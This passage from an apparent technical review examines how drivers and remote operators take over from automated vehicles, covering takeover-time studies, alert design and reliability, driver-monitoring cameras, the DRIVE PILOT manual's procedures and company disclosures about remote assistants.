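A car approaching the end of its mapped motorway can give minutes of notice, so experiments with a crash seconds ahead provide little evidence of how drivers behave in such a handover. Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested unhurried takeovers. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) summarises the study, and the thesis gives its details.

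Twenty-six people drove on a simulated motorway at 70 mph (113 km/h). Every 30 to 45 s, a voice asked them either to resume control or to switch the automation back on. The researchers told them to comply only when they felt safe doing so. In one drive they had no secondary task, and in another they read *National Geographic* whenever the automation was on.

When drivers were not reading a magazine, they took a median of 4.57 s to resume control, with individual times ranging from 1.98 to 25.75 s. When they were reading, the median was 6.06 s and the range was 3.18 to 20.99 s. Part of the difference was the time it took to put the magazine down. The slowest response came from a driver who was not reading, so banning secondary tasks would not prevent every slow response.

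These drivers had no reason to hurry, so some of the long times presumably reflect caution rather than difficulty. The times are a fair guide to planned handovers, but they probably overstate how long the same people would need in an emergency.

### Why the average is the wrong number

A lead time has to give slow drivers enough time to respond, as well as average ones. Eriksson argues for designing around the range of drivers, and notes that designers in other fields usually try to accommodate 90 per cent of people, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. This is difficult to do from many takeover studies because they report a mean without the range, and sometimes without the standard deviation.

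It is possible to estimate percentiles from a median and an interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the results. Takeover times are skewed, with many short times and a long tail of slow ones, so a log-normal curve fits them better than a bell curve. If *m* is the median and *q* the interquartile range, the time within which 95 per cent of responses come is approximately

*t*₉₅ = *m* × exp(1.645*σ*), where *σ* = arsinh(*q*/2*m*) / 0.674.

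For the readers, *m* is 6.06 s and *q* is 2.39 s, which gives about 9.8 s. The table uses this method for the unhurried takeovers. For the steering times of the 7 s group in the BMW simulator, it uses an equivalent method based on the mean and standard deviation.

| Experiment | Typical time | Estimated 95th percentile | Estimated share slower than 6 s | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold and colleagues, 7 s before a crash | 3.65 s (mean) | 6.1 s | 6% | Not given |
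| Eriksson and Stanton, no secondary task | 4.57 s (median) | 7.0 s | 15% | 25.75 s |
| Eriksson and Stanton, reading | 6.06 s (median) | 9.8 s | 51% | 20.99 s |

In the fog example, 6 s would be enough for about half of the readers if they responded as they did in the simulator. Even with the figures for more urgent takeovers, about one driver in 17 would respond too late. The estimates also understate how long the very slowest drivers take, because a log-normal curve fitted to the middle of the data would almost never produce a time of 25.75 s in a few hundred takeovers.

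UN Regulation 157 normally allows 10 s before a car begins to stop, which looks more reasonable, at least for planned events. By the same estimate, about 4 per cent of unhurried readers would need longer, but the regulation's escalating warnings should speed some of them up.

Liang and colleagues propose setting the lead time by predicting how long a particular driver will take in a particular situation and adding a buffer. They also warn against giving too much notice, because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. Their proposal suits planned handovers, but the car in the fog example cannot warn the driver any earlier. With the same monitor, it would have to travel at no more than 17 m/s (61 km/h), instead of 25 m/s, to give a reading driver 9.8 s. At 25 m/s, it would need a sensor that could detect fog at 295 m. Knowing that the driver is reading would still be useful,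 because the car could slow down before there was any fog to detect.

### Regaining stable control

The driver's first action is only the start of manual driving. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) measured what happened during the next minute in the University of Leeds simulator. They reported results for 37 experienced drivers on a three-lane motorway with a 70 mph speed limit. The automation switched off every six minutes in one drive, and in another whenever the driver had looked away from the road for 10 s or more.

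In both drives, the drivers made few steering corrections in the first 10 s after the automation switched off. The number of corrections then rose sharply, and steering settled only after 35 to 40 s. When the automation switched off because drivers were looking away, their gaze took 15 to 20 s to return to the road and kept wandering for up to 40 s. Drivers kept to their lane better when the automation switched off on a regular schedule, although the difference was not statistically significant.

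Merat and colleagues describe the first 10 to 15 s as a lag before drivers resumed control. This is much longer than most takeover times, but the two are not directly comparable, because the automation gave no advance request and the researchers inferred the lag from average steering activity in 5 s blocks rather than from each driver's first input. A driver on a gently curving road may also have little to correct at first.

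The 35 to 40 s figure is harder to dismiss, because steering and gaze both took about that long to settle. If it applied to the fog example, a driver who took over at the edge of the fog would steer unsteadily inside it for roughly the next half-minute. Unless the driver also slowed down, reaching the wheel in time would help much less than one would expect from the 6 s figure.

### What simulators leave out

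Nearly all of these results come from simulators. Of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, five used a real car. Some features of the experiments make measured response times shorter than they would be on the road, and others make them longer.

Volunteers know that they are in an experiment about automated driving, and they often get several requests in one session. In both 2025 studies, each person took over nine times, and each request came 30 to 60 s after automated driving began. Someone using a motorway system might drive uneventfully for an hour before getting their first request in weeks. The 1 s difference between a first and a second takeover suggests that repeated trials make drivers seem faster than they would be on the road, and the difference could well be larger when requests are much further apart.

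The averages also tend to omit the worst outcome, a participant who never responds, because there is no takeover time to include. Partly for this reason, Zhang and colleagues say their analysis cannot show what lead time is safe. Crashes may depend on very rare cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, which an experiment with 20 or 30 alert volunteers will probably not include.

On the other hand, a simulated crash cannot hurt anyone, so drivers may feel less need to hurry. Simulators are therefore better for showing that using a handheld phone slows drivers' responses than for measuring the exact delay.

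### Takeovers on real roads

In *Transition to Manual*, Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017) repeated the unhurried experiment on two English motorways. Twelve drivers used a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, which steered and controlled speed under their supervision. A tablet beside the dashboard displayed the same requests as in the simulator, and a safety driver sat in the passenger seat. The median time to resume control was 3.08 s, about 1.5 s less than in the simulator condition without a secondary task. The slowest response took 15.41 s.

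Real danger may have made the Tesla drivers respond faster than the simulator drivers, but the controls may have helped too. Simulator drivers had to press a touchscreen button, while Tesla drivers could brake, steer or push a stalk. The Tesla drivers had also taken extended driver training for insurance purposes, and nobody asked them to read. Response times had a long tail on the road as well, so slow responses are less likely to be just a product of the simulator.

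According to Eriksson's thesis, Google reported that its professional test drivers responded even faster, in an average of 0.84 s across 272 events on public roads. Their job was to supervise a prototype, so the figure is a poor guide to how quickly an owner would respond after being told that they can look away.

The largest recent road dataset covers ordinary drivers, but it contains no standard takeover requests from which to measure response times. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 video clips of 364 drivers switching from Level 2 assistance to manual driving. They selected 6,206 takeovers in which the driver stayed in lane or kept following another car, and excluded planned turns, lane changes and stops at lights. In 66 per cent of the takeovers that involved steering or braking, drivers had begun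 to act before the system switched off.

Wang and Zhou also calculated the time to collision, which is the distance to the car in front divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was closing on the one ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the 5 s after the system switched off than in the 5 s before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 s after the system switched off.

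Some further decline in the time to collision is almost inevitable after a takeover. If a car is closing on another at a constant speed, that time falls by one second every second until someone brakes hard enough to reverse it. The decline therefore doesn't show that most drivers made matters worse, but it does mean that the danger can peak after the driver has taken over. Wang and Zhou recommend that collision-avoidance systems keep assessing the risk during this period, which seems right, since a car that withdrew its help at the driver's first touch could do so while the danger was still growing.

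### Remote operators

All the times above are for people in a real or simulated driver's seat, so they don't apply directly to a remote operator, who may be helping another vehicle when the request arrives. A driver who looks up from a magazine already knows which road they are on, roughly how fast they are going and what the weather was like a few minutes ago. A remote operator who has just connected to the vehicle has to work all this out from video and any other data the vehicle sends.

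In some ways the simulator is closer to remote operation than to real driving, because its drivers also look at screens and face no physical danger. Even there, drivers who had been in the car throughout needed 15 to 20 s to return their attention to the road after looking away. A remote operator also needs time to answer the request and receive the video, and can check a blind spot only if a camera covers it.

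Suppose an operator takes 5 s to answer, the video arrives 0.5 s late, and the operator needs 10 s to understand the scene and 2 s to choose an instruction. These invented figures add up to 17.5 s, and a car at 25 m/s travels about 440 m in that time. The example car would reach the fog after 6 s, so it would have to slow down or stop by itself, and the remote operator would decide what it does next.

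## How the content and reliability of alerts change what people do

In a typical takeover experiment, the driver hears a sound and sees a symbol, and the request is genuine. Engineers can also display the system's confidence, give a series of warnings, or explain the reason for an alert. On the road, some alerts will be false, and the system will sometimes fail to give one when it should. The content and reliability of alerts affect how quickly people act and how much they watch the road between alerts.

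### Showing confidence all the time

Engineers can show the operator a system's confidence number continuously or use it only to trigger an alert when it falls below a threshold. A continuous display can reveal trouble earlier, but only if the operator is looking at it.

In a 2013 driving experiment described in *Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019), Beller, Heesen and Vollrath showed drivers a symbol only in unclear situations, such as when the car ahead was straddling two lanes. The symbol was a face with an uncertain expression and hand gestures. Drivers got no takeover request and had to decide for themselves whether to step in. When the automation failed, drivers who had the symbol intervened with more time left before a collision.

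Helldin, Falkman and colleagues used a row of seven bars to show the automation's current ability. Drivers with the bars looked away from the road for longer than drivers without them, yet took over control faster. The two results are compatible if drivers used the bars to choose when to look up.

Beller's symbol raised trust in the automation, while Helldin's bars lowered it. Either effect can be good or bad, because a display should lower trust when the system is about to fail and raise it when it isn't.

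Kunze and colleagues tested a finer display with 34 volunteers, only some of whom saw it. The display showed a stylised heartbeat that sped up from 50 beats per minute in clear air to 140 when fog cut visibility to about 90 m. The car drove itself for 20 minutes on a simulated motorway at 70 mph (113 km/h) while the volunteers did a visual search task on a tablet. In thick fog, the system issued its only takeover request, 7 s before the car would have hit a stopped vehicle.

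| Average result | With heartbeat | Without heartbeat |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first control input | 2.09 s | 2.36 s (difference not significant) |
| Shortest time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |

The heartbeat display made takeovers safer but not significantly faster. Its main effect came before the takeover request. In the last 40 s, when the fog was thickest, drivers with the display increased the share of time they spent looking at the road by about 22 percentage points. Drivers without the display could see the same fog through the windscreen, but they did not significantly change how they divided their attention, and their trust in the system did not fall.

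However, drivers who had the display reported more effort and solved fewer search tasks, even in clear air. Before the request, they spent 12 per cent of their time looking at the heartbeat, and they disliked having to keep checking it. Kunze and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who watched such displays for long periods missed changes. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground after its crew missed small letters on a display indicating that the ship had lost its satellite position.

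The experiment's conditions also favored the display. The displayed heart rate followed the simulated fog exactly, so it was never wrong, whereas a real confidence number would sometimes be wrong. The screen flashed red for half a second when the rate rose, which made the display partly an alert. Kunze and colleagues cite aviation and military experiments, including one by McGuirl and Sarter (2003), in which uncertainty information improved performance, so the benefit is probably not limited to fog or cars.

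### A bar, a chime and an interrupted video

*Using Human-Machine Interfaces to Convey Feedback in Automated Vehicles* (Gaspar, Shull and colleagues, University of Iowa, 2019) compares continuous and threshold displays more directly. In the study, 60 drivers answered trivia questions on a tablet during a 40-minute simulated drive. One group received only takeover requests. A second group also saw a confidence bar, which turned from green to yellow 5 s before a request, as the system lost sight of a lane line. A third group received the same requests and saw the same bar, but also heard a chime when it turned yellow.

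Both groups with the bar looked up sooner after the request, and the group that also had the chime took over significantly faster than either of the others. Gaspar and colleagues conclude that both continuous displays sped up takeovers, but they report no significant difference between the bar alone and the plain request, so most of the speedup seems to come from the chime.

The bar had only three levels, and it gave drivers 5 s more notice of a genuine request than the first group got. The experiment is therefore better evidence for early warnings than for continuous displays.

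*An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues, 2024) gives stronger evidence against relying on a silent display. In a simulator, 215 people watched entertaining videos on a head-up display while the car drove itself. One group had coloured bars beside the video that grew and changed from green towards red as uncertainty rose. For a second group, a message to check the environment replaced the picture when uncertainty was high, though the sound continued. A third group had both, and a fourth had only the video.

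Adding only the bars made drivers' monitoring worse than with the video alone. Interrupting the video worked better because drivers then began to alternate between the video and the road. This effect was stronger when the bars warned of the interruption. Drivers with only the bars may have treated them as a substitute for looking outside, but eye-tracking data cannot establish that.

It therefore seems better to rely mainly on a threshold alert that the driver cannot easily ignore, with a continuous display as an optional addition. The display is easier to justify for someone whose job is to watch instruments, such as a pilot, than for someone watching a film.

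### Warning in stages

A staged alert starts with a mild request and becomes more demanding if the problem grows. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond mere take-over requests*, tested one for places where the driver might need to take over. Their 41 participants used a tablet while the simulated car drove along rural and city roads. Twelve seconds before a zebra crossing, a gong sounded, a yellow eye appeared on the dashboard and a voice said "Please monitor". The car kept driving and, if it detected pedestrians on the crossing, issued a takeover request 7 s later. If the crossing was empty, it withdrew the monitoring request after passing.

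On another drive, the same people received only the takeover request. It came 5 s before a collision on both drives, so the comparison isolates the effect of the earlier request. When participants received the earlier request, they looked at the road, responded faster to the takeover request and kept a longer minimum time to collision. They also reported lower workload and higher trust.

This kind of monitoring request needs a map and the car's position, but the car's sensors don't have to detect the hazard first. That could help in the fog example, where the monitor first detected the fog at 200 m. At 25 m/s, the car travels 300 m in 12 s, so the camera could not give the driver 12 s of notice. However, the car could issue a request to watch the road on a stretch where the forecast or past records made fog likely.

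*How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers’ Takeover* used an even earlier request, 30 s before the takeover. Drivers took about 2 s to look at the road after the alert without this request, but most took less than 0.5 s with it, presumably because many were already looking. Lu and colleagues describe a second 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, in which drivers who kept their hands on the wheel while monitoring took over sooner than drivers who only watched, and fewer of them failed to act.

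Planned ODD exits leave time for alerts with more stages. *When there is no rush to take over* (2026) tested a three-stage request at a motorway exit with 32 drivers in a simulator. The stages gave information, then a warning, then a command, through speech, moving images or both. Drivers looked at the road sooner, took over faster and had lower mental workload than with a single request. The benefit was greatest for women and for drivers who acted only after the command. These group differences are tentative because the sample was small, but a gain among late responders would be valuable because the slowest drivers determine how much lead time a system needs.

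*Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (Tekkesinoglu and Kunze, 2025) tested an uncertainty alert before the takeover request in an online study of 60 people. With the alert, participants rated notice time and preparedness higher and better understood the reason for the request. But the alert only modestly reduced the difficulty of switching from a distracting task. These ratings are weak evidence of how quickly people would take the wheel, because participants were at a computer.

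### Sound, vibration and words

A driver reading a book may not see a light on the dashboard. In a meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, alerts that drivers could hear or feel were associated with shorter takeover times than alerts they could only see. A vibrating seat can reach someone wearing headphones, and it is one way to give the haptic warning under UN Regulation 157, but a driver can't tell from a simple buzz whether the problem is fog or a closed lane.

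Alerting people through more than one sense is also a common recommendation. The UK government's evidence review *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems* includes multimodal interfaces among possible remedies for inattention. A summary from the research organisation NatCen specifies sound, images and touch. These suggestions are drawn from the literature and leave open how insistent each signal should be.

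A more forceful way to get drivers' attention is to switch off the device they are looking at. In half of the takeovers with a request, Gaspar and colleagues blacked out the tablet 0.3 s before the alert. Drivers looked up sooner but took control later than when the tablet stayed on. Looking up evidently did not mean they were ready to drive, and the blackout would have seemed successful if the study had measured only glances.

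The wording of an alert can include the reason for it or the action required. Telling people what action to take seems to help them choose the right response more than it helps them start responding sooner. When simulator drivers saw an arrow or a coloured carpet overlaid on the road ahead, they chose correctly between braking and changing lane more often, but their first reaction to the takeover request was no faster.

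Errors in an automated system's explanations can lower people's confidence in the system. In *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), people rated their confidence in an automated car's driving at 5.2 on a ten-point scale when its explanations were accurate, 3.7 when the explanations had a low level of errors, and 2.8 when they had a high level. Comfort and willingness to rely on the car also fell.

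An alert can accurately report only what its monitor detects. An ODD monitor can identify low visibility as the reason for an alert, but an out-of-distribution monitor may detect only that the image is unusual. In that case, "Camera unreliable, take over" is better than a guess about fog. Instructions need the same caution, because a system that can no longer interpret the road ahead has little basis for recommending a lane change.

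### False alarms and missed alerts

A monitor's reliability affects both compliance, which means acting when an alert sounds, and reliance, which means not acting when none does. A driver who brakes at every warning is complying, and one who keeps reading because no warning has sounded is relying.

Suppose two monitors each assess 100 stretches of road, 50 of which contain a hazard. One detects all 50 hazards but also raises 30 false alarms. The other raises no false alarms but misses 30 hazards. Both are right 70 per cent of the time.

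| | Monitor with false alarms | Monitor with misses |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that are true | 50 of 80 | 20 of 20 |
| Stretches without an alert that contain a hazard | 0 of 20 | 30 of 80 |
| Sensible response to an alert | Check before acting | Act at once |
| Sensible response to no alert | Carry on | Keep checking the road |

If people followed this logic exactly, false alarms would reduce only compliance, and misses would reduce only reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) tested this in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. Thirty-two students performed a tracking task while watching for system failures with the help of an automated aid. Misses appeared to reduce only reliance. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and hurt overall performance more than misses did.

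Given this result, it is risky to set a very sensitive threshold on the assumption that false alarms are merely annoying. If false alarms reduce people's trust in the whole system, people may start checking it even when there is no alert, and lose the time the automation was supposed to save. The students, though, were doing a laboratory task and could easily check the system, whereas a driver who ignores an alert may not find out in time that it was true.

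Lu and colleagues cite two driving studies with similar results. Both found a "cry wolf" effect, in which people stop responding to alerts after too many false ones. Tijerina and colleagues (2017) found it when a car frequently issued uncertainty notices that required no response, and Naujoks, Kiesel and Neukum (2016) found it with false advisory warnings in automated driving.

Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined results from many experiments to estimate how unreliable an aid can be before people would do better without it. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* gives their estimate as 70 to 75 per cent reliability. It also cites Metzger and Parasuraman, who found that people did worse with an imperfect aid than without one. This may be partly because people expect automation to be perfect, and so underestimate its reliability once they have seen it fail.

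The 70 per cent figure is nevertheless a poor design rule. The two monitors in the table are equally reliable, but people should respond to them in opposite ways. When hazards are rare, the percentage is even less informative. In the earlier base-rate calculation, a monitor was right in 99 per cent of driving segments, yet fewer than 1 per cent of its alerts were true. A monitor that never raised an alert would have been right in 99.99 per cent of segments. The threshold also depends on how well the person would do unaided, and a driver who is reading would detect very little.

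False early warnings may do less harm if the final alert is reliable. In a study by Gaspar and colleagues, only six of the ten drops in confidence preceded a takeover request, yet the group that heard a chime at each drop still took over fastest. However, the drive lasted only 40 minutes, which may be too short for drivers to learn to ignore the chime. On a real motorway, the share of drops followed by a takeover request could also be far lower.

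An unnecessary monitoring request disrupts the driver less than an unnecessary takeover request. Glancing up at an empty zebra crossing takes a second or two, whereas taking over means losing the use of the automation. It therefore makes sense to use a more sensitive threshold for monitoring requests than for takeover requests. But if monitoring requests come at every crossing for months, they can still cause a cry-wolf effect, in which drivers start to ignore them.

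### When no alert comes

If drivers learn that a takeover request always comes when they need to act, they may wait for it instead of acting on what they see. Lu and colleagues tested this on a final drive, in which the car issued the monitoring request, which asks drivers to watch the road, before a hazard but not the takeover request that should have followed. Participants responded later than when they received both alerts, and some did not respond at all.

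Gaspar and colleagues staged silent failures, in which drivers received no alert at all. Twice during the drive, the car drifted onto the right shoulder while the display still showed normal operation. Only one of the 60 drivers corrected the car in time both times. In 63 of the 120 failures, the driver looked up only after the simulator had jerked the car back into its lane. Afterwards, the drivers rated their chance of taking over without an alert at about the middle of a seven-point scale, which was far too optimistic.

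The trivia task probably made these results worse than they would be for a driver who was watching the road, but it is a reasonable approximation of Level 3 driving. The experiment also shows that a confidence display can falsely reassure drivers, because the bar is full and green when the monitor misses a failure.

*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments with similar results. Louw and colleagues found that after silent failures of lane keeping, drivers who were doing another task responded more slowly and left their lane more often. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues found that drivers braked later in silent failures than when driving manually.

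Wang and colleagues tried to make the automation's failures visible to drivers. In their study, 48 drivers supervised a simulated Level 2 car through six events in which it failed to respond to a hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. A head-up display showed boxes around the objects the system had detected, the path it planned to follow, both, or neither. A driver might notice that the pedestrian had no box, or that the planned path ran through the pedestrian. The researchers left out confidence scores to limit mental load.

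The boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation most, and the planned path increased their trust most. The statistical analysis suggests that the displays improved takeovers by improving awareness. Greater trust is less clearly a benefit when the system is failing. The approach also depends on the driver comparing the display with the road, so it could help a Level 2 driver who is supervising but would do little for a Level 3 driver who is reading.

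Experiencing one failure does not make people watchful for long. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) had drivers complete three simulated Level 3 drives, with a failure early or late in the last one. Trust fell immediately after the failure but recovered fully. Monitoring rose when the failure began and dropped as soon as it ended.

### Cameras that watch the driver

If the system may miss its own failures, one remedy is to keep the driver attentive all the time. Many cars track the driver's eyes and head with a camera and issue a reminder when the driver looks away for too long. These reminders largely avoid the base-rate problem because inattention is common, and a camera can observe it much more directly than a monitor can detect a rare error in the system's output.

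There is good evidence that drivers respond to reminders to pay attention. *Operational Evaluation of a Pre-Production L2 System HMI* (2025) followed 27 drivers for 14 months, during which they covered 354,768 miles (about 571,000 km) with a Level 2 system engaged, and found them highly responsive to the reminders. The study covered far more driving than any simulator experiment can, and lasted long enough for the novelty to wear off. However, a driver who looks up after a reminder might still not notice a hazard the car has missed.

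Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested that next step with real cars on a test track. Seventy-six drivers supervised a highly reliable system for about 30 minutes before it failed to respond to a stationary car or a large bag in the lane. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of them still hit the object while looking at it. Many apparently expected the car to avoid it because the system had worked faultlessly until then.

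Attention monitoring still has some value after the track result, because 55 drivers did avoid the object, and a driver who is looking at a phone has a much worse chance of doing so. But although a camera can easily measure where drivers are looking, it cannot easily measure whether they believe the car is about to brake. An alert that the driver must act can correct that belief in a way that a reminder to watch the road cannot.

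At Level 3 the camera has a narrower role, because drivers may look away from the road. The system can use it to check that they are awake and in their seat, as UN Regulation 157 requires, and to make a takeover request more insistent if they do not respond. Neither helps when the system does not detect its own failure and issues no request. To catch such failures, the driver would have to watch the road continuously, which is the Level 2 task that Level 3 is supposed to remove.

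## The procedures operators are given

A usable procedure for responding to an alert covers how to recognise it, what to do first, how long the operator has, what happens if nobody responds, when the automation may resume and what to record. Pilots have long had such procedures. Drivers and remote assistants have parts of them, but the published procedures offer little help when the conditions are fine but the system's output is doubtful.

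### Unreliable airspeed

An airliner calculates its airspeed from air pressure, which it measures partly through small tubes on the outside of the aircraft. If ice blocks the tubes, the displayed speed can be badly wrong, and the autopilot may switch itself off or act on the false reading. Checklists for unreliable airspeed differ between aircraft types, but they generally follow this order:

1. The pilots recognise the problem because the speed displays disagree, or because the speed does not fit the aircraft's nose angle and engine power.
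2. They switch off the autopilot and the automatic control of engine power.
3. They set a nose angle and engine power that they know from memory will keep the aircraft flying safely.
4. Once the aircraft is stable, they look up more exact settings in a table and compare the speed sources to find the faulty one.
5. They return to a speed source, and to the automation that uses it, only when they have good reason to think it is reliable.
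6. They report the fault so that engineers can inspect the aircraft.

The memorised nose angle and power do not depend on the doubtful reading, so the pilots can make the aircraft safe before they know which display is wrong. The procedure sets no time limit in seconds, but pilots memorise the first steps because looking them up would take too long. There is no automatic fallback, so the pilots must carry out the procedure themselves, which the crew of Air France flight 447 did not do in 2009. EASA's objective EXP-18 calls for procedures for the outputs of monitors, and this checklist would be a good model for them.

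### A Level 3 owner's manual

Mercedes-Benz's *S-Class DRIVE PILOT Supplement* (2024) is the US manual for a Level 3 system that drives on approved divided highways at up to 40 mph (65 km/h). When the system issues a takeover request, lights on the steering wheel pulse red, an intermittent tone sounds, and the display reads "Take full control of vehicle!" The driver should look at the road and get their bearings, put their hands on the wheel, and then steer, brake, accelerate or press one of two buttons on the wheel.

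If the driver does not respond, the tones speed up and the seat belt also gives a warning. After at most 10 s, in which a car at 40 mph covers about 180 m, the car brakes briefly as a last warning, switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill. It then applies the parking brake, unlocks the doors and, if possible, calls Mercedes-Benz's emergency centre. The driver can cancel the stop by taking control.

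The driver may switch DRIVE PILOT on again after an ordinary takeover as soon as white lamps on the buttons show that it is available. After an emergency stop, the driver must first restart the car. If a route event is known in advance, such as the end of the approved road, the lights turn yellow and the display counts down the remaining distance before any red alert.

This procedure is good in most respects, and it sensibly has the driver look at the road before making the first control input. Its main weakness is the button, which ends automated driving whether or not the driver has looked up, and may not return the car to manual driving. If the driver had already selected distance and steering assistance, those Level 2 functions start when DRIVE PILOT ends. Mercedes-Benz tells drivers to check the display for this, but a driver who was watching a film seconds earlier could easily believe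 that the car is still driving itself, or that it has stopped steering when it has not.

The lights could also confuse people. Pulsing turquoise means the driver has requested DRIVE PILOT but is still responsible for driving, steady turquoise means it is active, and flashing turquoise means the driver has switched it off.

The red message instructs the driver to take over without giving a reason. The same words appear for rain, a pedestrian near the lane, and a driver camera that can no longer detect the driver's eyes. The driver does have to take over in all three cases, but can't tell from the message where to look first.

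Drivers also have duties when there is no alert. The manual warns that in rare cases DRIVE PILOT may not react to contact from another road user, and so may not issue a takeover request. Drivers must take over if they detect evident irregularities. A British-English version from Mercedes-Benz also requires drivers to be ready to take over whenever "the circumstances require" it. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the US manual's suggestion that drivers use the time to play videos on the central display.

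The car records the time whenever control passes between driver and system and whenever it issues a takeover request. A separate recorder saves sensor data in some crashes and near-crashes.

### Warnings while the driver is supervising

At Level 2 the driver is already responsible, so the instructions are shorter. An older Mercedes-Benz manual describes a cruise control that follows the car ahead and can move off again after a brief stop in traffic. If it detects an obstacle as it moves off, it reduces acceleration and gives a visible and audible takeover warning. The driver "must stop the vehicle before reaching the obstacle or take evasive action". The manual gives no figure for how long the driver has to do this.

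The advice for degraded sensors is even milder. When the message "Camera View Reduced" appears, for example because of dirt, fog or heavy rain, the DRIVE PILOT supplement tells the driver to "drive on carefully" and clear any mist from the windscreen. If the message remains after about 15 minutes of driving, the driver should stop when traffic allows, clean the windscreen and restart the car.

Fifteen minutes is reasonable for a car that a person is driving, but far too long for someone relying on the camera to steer. The supplement says driving systems may be unavailable while the message is on, so the driver has to find out which ones still work. A better instruction would be to stop using steering assistance until the message clears.

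### Safety drivers

The main US guidance for safety drivers is J3018, SAE's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020). It covers how to train in-vehicle test drivers and conduct tests on public roads, but not remote driving. The first edition (SAE, 2015) already covered driver training, gradual progression to harder roads, data recording and guidelines for overriding the system. SAE assumed that a person would supervise every test, even of a system meant to be Level 5.

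SAE (2020) revised the document, upgrading it from an information report to a recommended practice and adding the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's guidance on how companies should select, train and oversee safety drivers. The consortium issued that guidance in 2019, the year after a test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was not watching the road.

A safety driver's procedure must begin with watching the system, because a prototype may fail without raising an alert. The driver therefore needs a rule for when to override it based on what they can see.

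Waiting to see whether the car will brake is a poor rule for a safety driver. Suppose a test car approaches a stopped lorry at 15 m/s (54 km/h). To stop in time at a comfortable 3 m/s², it must start braking 37.5 m away. If it doesn't, and the driver takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², the car needs 38.6 m to stop and hits the lorry. This happens even though the driver was attentive and began to react as soon as the car missed its braking point. With the average reaction time of 0.84 s that Google reported for its professional test drivers, the car would stop about 9 m short of the lorry.

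A safer rule is for the operator to have a foot over the brake before the car reaches its expected braking point, and to override the car if there is any doubt. This causes some unnecessary takeovers, which prevent engineers from seeing what the car would have done, but they can often find that out afterwards in simulation.

### What companies have disclosed about remote assistants

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote assistants work. All seven replied over the next two months, including Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's critical report on the replies, adds figures for connection delays that some of the companies supplied later.

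| Company | Where assistants work | Typical shift | One-way delay | Can a person drive the vehicle remotely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | 12 h | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 7 h 45 min | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst | No |
| Motional | Nevada | Not given | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | No |
| Nuro | United States | Not given | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | 7.5 h of active work | Not given | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph (16 km/h) |
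| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 9 h | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) | No, but staff can prompt a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph |
| Zoox | United States | Not given | 333 ms at worst | No |

The companies described their staffing and training in some detail in their letters but did not publish their operating procedures. All seven also declined to say how often their vehicles send requests for help, which makes it difficult to judge whether the companies have enough staff.

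Waymo treats its ratio of assistants to vehicles as confidential, but its letter contains enough information to estimate it. About 70 assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43 vehicles if the whole fleet is on the road. If each request took an assistant 30 s, 70 assistants could answer 140 requests a minute. If 1,000 cars requested help at once, as might happen in a power cut like the one that put traffic lights out in San Francisco, the last car would wait about seven minutes.

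The companies agree that a long wait is tolerable only if the vehicle can make itself safe first. Aurora says that a truck whose request gets no answer would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. Motional's vehicles stop if they lose the connection during a session. If an assistant cannot solve the problem, the car stays where it is and the company may send someone. None of the letters includes a time limit for an assistant's answer, though Waymo says the average is "a matter of seconds".

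Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, argue that assistants can help only after the vehicle has stopped, whereas a remote driver could take over while it is moving. Hans works for Vay, which sells remote driving. Motional's practice partly supports their claim, since its vehicles are typically stationary or moving very slowly when they get help. Waymo's cars keep making their own driving decisions while they wait for help, and usually resolve the question before anyone answers.

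### Qualifications and escalation

All the companies require driving licences, although Markey's office notes that Motional exempts a few staff who cannot get a licence because of a disability. Six of the seven letters also mention drug testing. May Mobility's instead describes an assessment by managers and a questionnaire before each shift about whether assistants are rested and sober. Motional trains assistants for about 60 days. May Mobility's trainees must pass tests in simulation before they assist real vehicles, first away from public roads and then on them, under supervision. Waymo certifies assistants separately for each type of request, and its software gives them only the tools they are certified to use. They must requalify every six months.

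About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and hold Philippine licences, which Markey's office considers a safety risk. Waymo trains them in local road rules and reserves the most complex tasks for a US team that handles collisions, the police and towing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports that after a collision with a child in Santa Monica, an assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

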